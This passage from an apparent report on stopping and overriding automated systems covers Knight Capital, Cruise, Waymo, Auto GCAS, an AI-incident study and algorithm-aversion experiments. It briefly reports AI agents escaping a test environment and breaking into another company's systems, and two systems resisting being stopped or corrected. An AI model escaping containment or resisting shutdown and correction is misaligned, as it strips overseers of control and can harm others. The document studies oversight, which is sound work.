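When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders in rapid succession. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their risk-monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

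Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This reactivated the old function on those servers too, and the router sent even more orders.

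The staff had noticed that something was wrong, but the decision to stop and the command itself failed. Disconnecting the router would have delayed genuine customer orders, which may have made a repair seem more attractive. But the eventual loss was more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes and finding the cause afterwards would have saved roughly $400 million.

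An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion in total, so a working limit might have tripped almost at once. The company knew how to build such a stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed their profit and loss limits.

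The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that required brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). Knight also agreed to pay for an independent review of how it installed software, linked its financial limits to its orders and responded to incidents. The breadth of that review matters because Knight had responded narrowly to an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without checking whether its other programs could also send wrong orders.

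### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis in San Francisco with no driver on board. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car and help it, but they did not watch each car continuously. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person, a Nissan, hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

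| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing, and the robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
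| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along the road |
| Within 5 | The remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after about 6 metres |

AI affected the first part of the accident. The car sped up towards the crossing because a machine-learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but then stopped in front of the Nissan. The car's cameras recorded the collision beside it, but the software did not treat it as a danger. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have missed her.

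After the crash, the Cruise robotaxi's software tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop in a place where another crash is less likely. It had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled out of the way of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also did not detect that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. The manoeuvre would therefore have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car.

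The car failed at the step of reaching a safe state. It had stopped, and staying still was the safest option for the pedestrian, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed far longer than that to respond, so nobody in Arizona could have intervened. One of Cruise's own reports concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before moving on. The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

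Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in the street and blocked traffic, which drew public criticism. Koopman suggests that this is why the company designed them to pull over automatically, since that makes a spurious stop less of a nuisance. After a collision, though, he argues that the car should wait briefly for remote staff to look, and should not move until its software has located everyone, including anyone under the car. If he is right, the pressure to avoid blocking traffic made it more likely that a car would move with someone underneath it, which is a much worse failure.

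Cruise also had to decide whether to stop the whole fleet. Its remote staff had seen and heard the pedestrian go under the car, yet 20 minutes later its incident team classed the accident as minor. The team raised the rating to major after two hours. Cruise kept its other cars on the road, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. The next day, the company met the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which could suspend its permits. According to Cruise, the department later said that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at that meeting.

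The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Cruise then halted driverless operations, recalled 950 vehicles and lost its chief executive. A regulator's power to stop a fleet depends on evidence the company holds, and here more than 100 employees knew about the dragging while the company was briefing officials and the press.

### The escalator at Davis station, 2026

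An escalator should be among the easiest machines to stop, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the red stop button. A stopped escalator is normally safe, although a sudden stop can throw riders off balance.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. Perez recounts from press reports that the man's clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows people passing for more than twenty minutes, most of them on the staircase alongside. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

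The step that failed was issuing the command. People could see the man, had the authority to act and were beside the button. Indifference does not fully explain the failure, since two people tried to help and Perez cites research in which a bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Those who pulled at him may not have realized they could stop the machine. Others may have assumed that somebody else had called for help, much as two overseers of the same AI system can each rely on the other to act.

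The transit agency had cameras in the station, but help did not arrive in time. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that experts and the man's family asked why staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. The local district attorney was still investigating when The Nightly's *Escalator accident* covered the death, so the public account rests on video and journalism rather than a completed official investigation.

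The MBTA responded to the death by showing announcements on station screens about where to find the escalator stop buttons, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In neighbouring Cambridge, the fire department advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, which saves them from having to search in an emergency (City of Cambridge, *Escalator Safety*, 2026).

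On 31 July, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that this time another rider pressed the stop button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. The announcements may have helped, but one incident isn't enough to establish that. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider who pressed the button was just ahead of her. That rider was therefore better placed to act than people on a staircase at five in the morning.

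### The limits of accident reports

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was at the time. Knight's 97 e-mails look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30. To judge whether staff should have acted on them, we would also need to know how many similar e-mails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. The Lion Air crew's problem looks simple to anyone who already knows which sensor was faulty, but the pilots had to find that fault among several alarms.

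To avoid blaming operators unfairly, some investigators limit what they judge. Germany's BFU states that its only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In its report on the 737 MAX, the US NTSB said it left analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. Neither agency's report was meant as a verdict on the crews, although the public often blames the operator anyway. A fairer way to find out what the crews could have managed is to give other pilots the same alarms in a simulator without telling them the cause.

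The source of a report also matters. Knight settled with its regulator without admitting or denying most of the findings. Smith (2024) pointed out that the main report on Cruise's conduct came from a law firm whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those inside General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both company-commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible, which makes the reports' admissions more credible than their excuses.

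Even unbiased accident reports could not show how often a stop works, because investigators never examine most successful stops. Suppose one type of switch fails on 10 demands out of 1,000 and another fails on 10 out of 20. If every failure causes an accident and every accident leads to a report, each switch appears in ten reports, yet the second fails 50 times as often per demand. The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX worked on the flight before the Lion Air crash, but investigators documented that flight in detail mainly because the aircraft crashed on the next one.

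Incident databases have the same gap on a larger scale. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. This is not a failure rate for stops, because the databases omit stops that worked before anyone came to harm and include some incidents in which nobody could have stopped the system. Among the incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, the technical means of stopping the system was usually missing when the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent. When the harm was informational or economic, people more often lacked the legal authority to stop the system.

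Successful stops are occasionally investigated too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing whose they were.

A single well-documented accident can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The Lion Air crash, for example, disproved Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the fault immediately. But estimating how often pilots do respond in time requires a record of every flight on which the fault occurred, including those that landed safely.

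## Records of automated systems in service

By the early 1990s, engineers had a working system that could save pilots by pulling a fighter jet up before it hit the ground, but the US Air Force halted the programme on the basis of its accident data. Accident reports leave out flights that landed safely, and a similar gap in the Air Force's data led to this decision. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, how Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that the data "did not have denominators". Mapes obtained the number of hours flown and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

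### A machine that overrides the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It is a form of run-time assurance in which the pilot acts as the complex controller.

Auto GCAS predicts the jet's path from its position and performance and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, if the predicted path meets the terrain, the autopilot abruptly rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets control back.

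The designers had to satisfy three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the purpose of the system, but it is the lowest of the design priorities. The designers therefore accept that some jets may crash that an earlier or harsher recovery would have saved. In return, pilots rarely have a reason to switch the system off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up. In a dive at 900 feet a second, acting one second earlier would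 mean taking control 900 feet higher, where a pilot on an attack run may fully intend to be.

Pilots can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the Air Force and NASA. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists the ability to interrupt a recovery or switch the system off among the requirements. The pilot keeps final authority, but the F-16 recovers unless the pilot intervenes, so the recovery still happens if the pilot is unconscious. An ordinary stop button requires a conscious operator to press it.

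### Twelve aircraft saved

In May 2016, a student pilot flying a jet over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student to recover as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" at about 11,000 feet and "pull up" at about 8,000.

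The alarm and the instructor had both detected the danger in time, but the student, the only person who could move the controls, was unconscious. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student had woken up or the system had acted, and found out only from the cockpit recording.

Two cases from 2020 provide better evidence of what would have happened without Auto GCAS. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the pilots lost consciousness at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and that the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the recovery and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center judged that their own actions would have come too late to prevent a crash.

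The number of saves has grown since the system entered service:

| Date of count | Pilots saved | F-16s saved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 | 10 |
| December 2026 | at least 13 | 12 |

The latest count comes from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel, who announced that the Israeli air force would install the ground collision avoidance system on its F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), on the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, reported the announcement. In that count, more pilots than aircraft survived, presumably because one jet had two people on board.

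According to Shapiro, the Air Force had forecast that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites another forecast, that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft. The number of pilots saved already exceeds both forecasts.

Before the system entered service, testers triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, they support a probability of failure on demand below about 0.0018 with 95 per cent confidence, which is in the SIL 2 range. Few human overrides have nearly as much supporting evidence.

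Calculating a success rate for Auto GCAS would require a count of the crashes it should have prevented but didn't, in addition to its twelve saves. For example, a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team died in 2018 after losing consciousness, but an investigator could count the death as a failure only after confirming that the jet had the system and that it was on. A full record would also include needless recoveries. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* warns that premature activations and false alarms can disrupt pilots and weaken their trust.

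Even estimates of the size of the original problem differ. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, while AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Both attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The best measure of the benefit would be the rate of these crashes per flying hour before and after 2014, on jets with and without the system.

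### When a machine should have this power

Auto GCAS is the strongest case for a machine that briefly overrides a person, but it operates under favourable conditions. The ground is mapped and does not move. A pilot who is unconscious or disoriented has worse information than the computer and no time to improve it. If the system acts unnecessarily, it usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

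At the hypothetical water plant, the automatic stop that protects the pipes from high pressure meets similar conditions. The gauge measures the danger directly, the operator has no time to react, and the pumps can restart afterwards. Letting a machine overrule the operator on the chlorine dose would be much harder to defend. The machine could be wrong about the river's water quality for hours, and the operator might know about a sewage spill that no sensor had detected.

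*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* points out that Auto GCAS also contains no machine learning. Its record therefore supports placing simple, heavily tested limits on a controller that sometimes fails, but not giving a learned system the same authority over a person.

The US Navy is also adopting the system, and Aviation Week reports that installation will begin. The Navy's Super Hornets already have equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead, but a warning depends on a pilot who can hear it and respond, which the student over Arizona could not do. The Navy believes Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal accidents over two decades in the F/A-18 family, which includes the Super Hornet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

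Pilots sometimes leave a machine in control even when they could take over. Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft by itself, was first used in a real emergency on a twin-engine turboprop near Denver. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports that the system engaged automatically after cabin pressure fell too low. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious, but the aircraft was in cloud over mountains and collecting ice, so they let the system finish the landing. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it illustrates that a low override rate can include deliberate, sensible decisions not to intervene.

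### What a robotaxi does when it cannot continue

Unlike a fighter jet, a car can stop. Robotaxis generally stop when their software cannot determine what to do, and then request remote help, the engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025).

Robotaxi companies differ in how much they use remote access to monitor and control their vehicles, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its remote staff fleet response agents. According to *Fleet response*, a 2024 post on Waymo's website, these agents answer queries from the car and can suggest a path, while the car's software continues to do the driving.

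Remote help works for a car that has stopped somewhere safe and can wait for an answer. It offers little protection in an emergency. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the car had started to drag a pedestrian before the remote staff connected. Remote help also requires a working phone network and enough people to answer, and in San Francisco both were lacking at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

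On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and many of them stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

When a traffic light is dark, Waymo's software treats the junction as one where every driver must stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that its choice is the safest one. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During a power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

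Such a backlog can form within minutes, as a rough calculation shows. If 20 remote staff take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send 10 requests a minute and get answers almost immediately. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing still and the next one to send a request waits five minutes for an answer. The staff could have kept up if the cars had sent a third fewer requests during the power cut.

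A company that sets staffing by the average number of requests assumes that cars get into difficulty independently. The power cut was a common cause, like the river mud that coats both analysers at the water plant. It led cars across the city to request help, and mobile networks also failed, which threatened the cars' link to the staff meant to answer them.

Stopping also became less safe as more cars stopped. Drivers can usually go around one stationary car. But Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. Axios raised the more serious possibility that hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire.

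Waymo suspended its service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which avoided putting the whole fleet back on the road at once. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". A company that monitors the queue as well as the individual cars could order its fleet to park while spaces are still available.

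Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the record also needs to include the failed attempts. If one attempt in a hundred had left a car stuck, about 70 cars would have blocked junctions, enough to jam a city centre.

In response, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests that reach a person. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Human approval, an apparent safeguard for each car, caused delays when the whole fleet needed it, and Waymo decided to rely on it less. Whether this makes the streets safer depends on how often those checks had caught a real mistake, which operators should record before they remove a check.

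Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports renewed calls for stricter rules. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof, after a badly handled power cut, that a company can handle an earthquake. A good rehearsal would trigger help requests from several hundred cars at once, with part of the phone network switched off.

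### The freeway ban and Waymo's crash record

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

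The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), posted in August, cites the company's safety data as evidence that it is already making roads safer. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but injury crashes are common enough that such a large difference over so many miles is hard to dismiss as luck.

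The crash figures can be accurate and the freeway ban justified too. A fleet with few crashes can still mishandle unusual situations. A car that ignores a police barrier doesn't add to the injury count if the road beyond happens to be clear. Even this record is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about three in 270 million miles.

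Freeways also make the fallback harder. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane may get hit from behind, which is a more serious risk than annoying people by blocking a city lane. Waymo's good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a car on a freeway cannot continue.

California's order stopped one use of the system and allowed the others to continue. Neither a passenger nor a remote agent could have done this, because it required authority over the whole fleet and evidence from several cars. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls for wider problems, and one of the recalls had no remedy yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

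### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Aircraft and robotaxi records cover systems whose operators paid attention to safety. In the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined a much wider range of AI, from chatbots and fake videos to sentencing software. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms run by a nonprofit.

Perez began with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, set aside 80 to develop the method, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, Perez asked what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

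Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80 per cent. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product after the damage was complete did not qualify. The other 241 cases divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
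| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-out acting in real time | 32 |

Only about one stop in eight was made by the kind of automatic switch people usually have in mind. Others were decisions by a company or regulator. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of it starting to produce racist messages, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash.

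Perez judged that a stop was conceivable in every one of the 972 cases where none occurred. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop, or nobody had built the technology to carry one out. The missing element depended heavily on the kind of harm:

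| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. An example of missing technology is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a white lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. A court order could not have stopped the car in time.

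This suggests that different operators need different remedies. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants may mainly need someone with the power to suspend it. A plant or a vehicle fleet is more likely to need a stop that works quickly enough. But the physical category also includes chatbots and similar systems, which accounted for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Vehicles accounted for 15 and robots for nine.

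### Two language models as coders

Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify all 1,400 incidents, because reading them with a trained team would have been slow and expensive. Neither model saw the other's answers. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, and applied definitions Perez had fixed beforehand.

The models' answers matched in 91 per cent of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 per cent on what had stopped the system and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Some answers match by chance, particularly when most are "no stop". Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, so the answers about feasibility are the least dependable.

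Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases personally and the rest by rules written in advance. The last rule favoured the answer that weakened Perez's argument. Deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80 to about 86 per cent.

The two models could agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the error rate across the whole set should be lower. But two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, just as a monitor can share the blind spots of the AI it monitors.

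The finding that most gaps are legal also depends on a choice Perez made at the start. The instructions counted harms from fake images and similar AI-generated content as missing authority, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. Both models gave this rule as a reason in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share attributed to missing authority would drop from 80 to 41 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but a reader who thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can reliably detect fake content would lower the figure. The result for physical harm depends less on this choice.

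### The stops that never reach a database

A bigger difficulty is that the database, like accident reports, leaves out most successful stops. A list of crashes would omit the 12 jets that Auto GCAS saved. The Air Force can count them because the aircraft keep recordings and an official body investigates near misses.

Perez acknowledges this bias and notes that the database includes some near harms, though nobody has labelled them, so their number is unknown. Visible problems such as fake videos also attract more reports than failures that stay hidden inside a company. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies only to publicly reported AI harm.

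The same bias complicates a finding that looks encouraging. Of the systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, 32 per cent were stopped, compared with 18 per cent of simpler tools. People may watch autonomous systems more closely, or journalists may be more likely to write about a robot when it causes enough trouble for an authority to step in. Perez also warns that the models had difficulty rating how autonomous a system was.

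Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, which is the situation the mathematical models of shutdown address. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Both cases can be explained without assuming that the machine wanted to stay on. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so it provides little evidence about the most capable recent systems.

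### Losing the skill to work without the machine

When an automated system is stopped, someone often has to do its work by hand. A study of colonoscopies in Poland provides some evidence from ordinary practice on the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

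| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

After the doctors had been exposed to AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without its help fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the exposure caused a 6-point drop, then in about one of every 17 unaided examinations the doctors would miss an adenoma they would previously have found.

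That result is worrying for anyone whose fallback is an experienced professional, since three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. Such a fast loss is also a reason to look for other explanations. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that doesn't account for a heavier workload.

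The doctors may also have lost a habit rather than a skill. Someone who expects a coloured box around a growth may search less actively when there is none. If so, a reminder or a few AI-free days might quickly restore the old detection rate, whereas a lost skill would take longer to recover. Researchers could distinguish the two by following the same doctors for several weeks after switching the AI off. A stronger study would also introduce AI at some centres and delay it at others, so that changes in patients and workload affected both groups.

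The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, which works to reduce accidents in private and light aircraft, warned in November 2026 that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto GCAS prevents such crashes in fighters, so one kind of automation may protect pilots from a danger that another kind has increased.

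Pilots might take more risks because they have Auto GCAS. Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot who led trials of the system, told AFRL that pilots cannot use it "as a crutch" and should fly as though it were not there. This advice is sound but hard to follow for years. The Air Force could check whether pilots follow it by comparing how low and how steeply they fly before and after their jets get the system.

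The water plant can measure its operators' skills in a similar way. Before installing the AI, it should record how well each operator controls chlorine and pressure by hand in different seasons. It can then repeat the measurements every few months on days without AI. If it waits until people suspect that the operators' skills have declined, it will have no earlier results to compare them with.

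## Surveys and experiments on whether an override creates trust

Most people have to decide whether to rely on an AI system before it has much of a service record. Often their main reassurance is that somebody can stop or overrule it. In experiments, being able to overrule an algorithm makes people more willing to rely on it, even when they can overrule very little. This extra reliance helps when the algorithm is better than the person using it, but does harm when the algorithm is bad and the override can't make up for it.

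### Forecasts that people can adjust

People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when those mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers said was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and making every forecast themselves, and 32 per cent chose the model. In another group, anyone who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles,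 and 76 per cent chose it. When people who chose the model could replace any ten of its 20 forecasts, 73 per cent chose it.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could move each forecast:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

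A change of 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of an error of 17.5 percentiles, but it attracted nearly as many people as a change five times as large. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect from the size of the change. The true gap between the 10-percentile and 2-percentile groups could be as large as 12 percentage points.

In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, saw how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30 per cent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, although everyone had used the same model. Control may not be the only reason, because people who could not change the forecasts made none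 of their own in the first round and so never found out how bad theirs were.

The override improved accuracy mainly by making people more willing to use the model. In the second round, people who could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who could change them without limit were off by 20.3, and those who made their own forecasts by 24.5. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often made the model's forecasts worse by changing them, but consider this acceptable if it gets people to use the model at all.

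That argument depends on the model being good. Suppose a faulty model is off by 35 percentiles but people believe it is as accurate as the real one. If 47 per cent use it unchanged and the rest make their own forecasts with an error of 24.5, the average error is 29.4. Letting people change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raises its use to 68 per cent. Even if every change were in the right direction and as large as possible, the average error would rise to 30.3, because the extra users would add more error than the changes removed.

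### Replications and a weaker result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. The share who chose the model was 51 per cent when they had to take its predictions unchanged and 74 per cent when they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles. That gap of 23 percentage points matches the one in Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment.

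Some participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information. Of these, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw no charts, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a study would need 1,289 people to reliably detect such a small effect of transparency on accuracy. They also note that participants saw the charts only once and may not have studied them. Giving people a little control therefore increased uptake more than showing them how the model worked, though understanding the model would be more useful for catching its errors.

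A third team found a much smaller effect. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to choose between an algorithm's recommendation and one from another participant who was just as accurate. People preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the ability to monitor and adjust the recommendation raised this by only 7 percentage points.

The difference may be due to the alternative people were given. In the earlier experiments they chose between the model and their own judgement, so being able to adjust the model let them keep some of the control they would otherwise have given up. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people make small changes raised their use of an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and their use of another person's forecasts by almost as much, from 21 to 41 per cent. If people like to keep some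 control over any adviser, the option to adjust should have little effect on which adviser they prefer.

More troublingly, Sele and Chugunova found that participants who could override the recommendation were less likely to do so when it was least accurate. Having a human in the loop made the final decisions less accurate overall.

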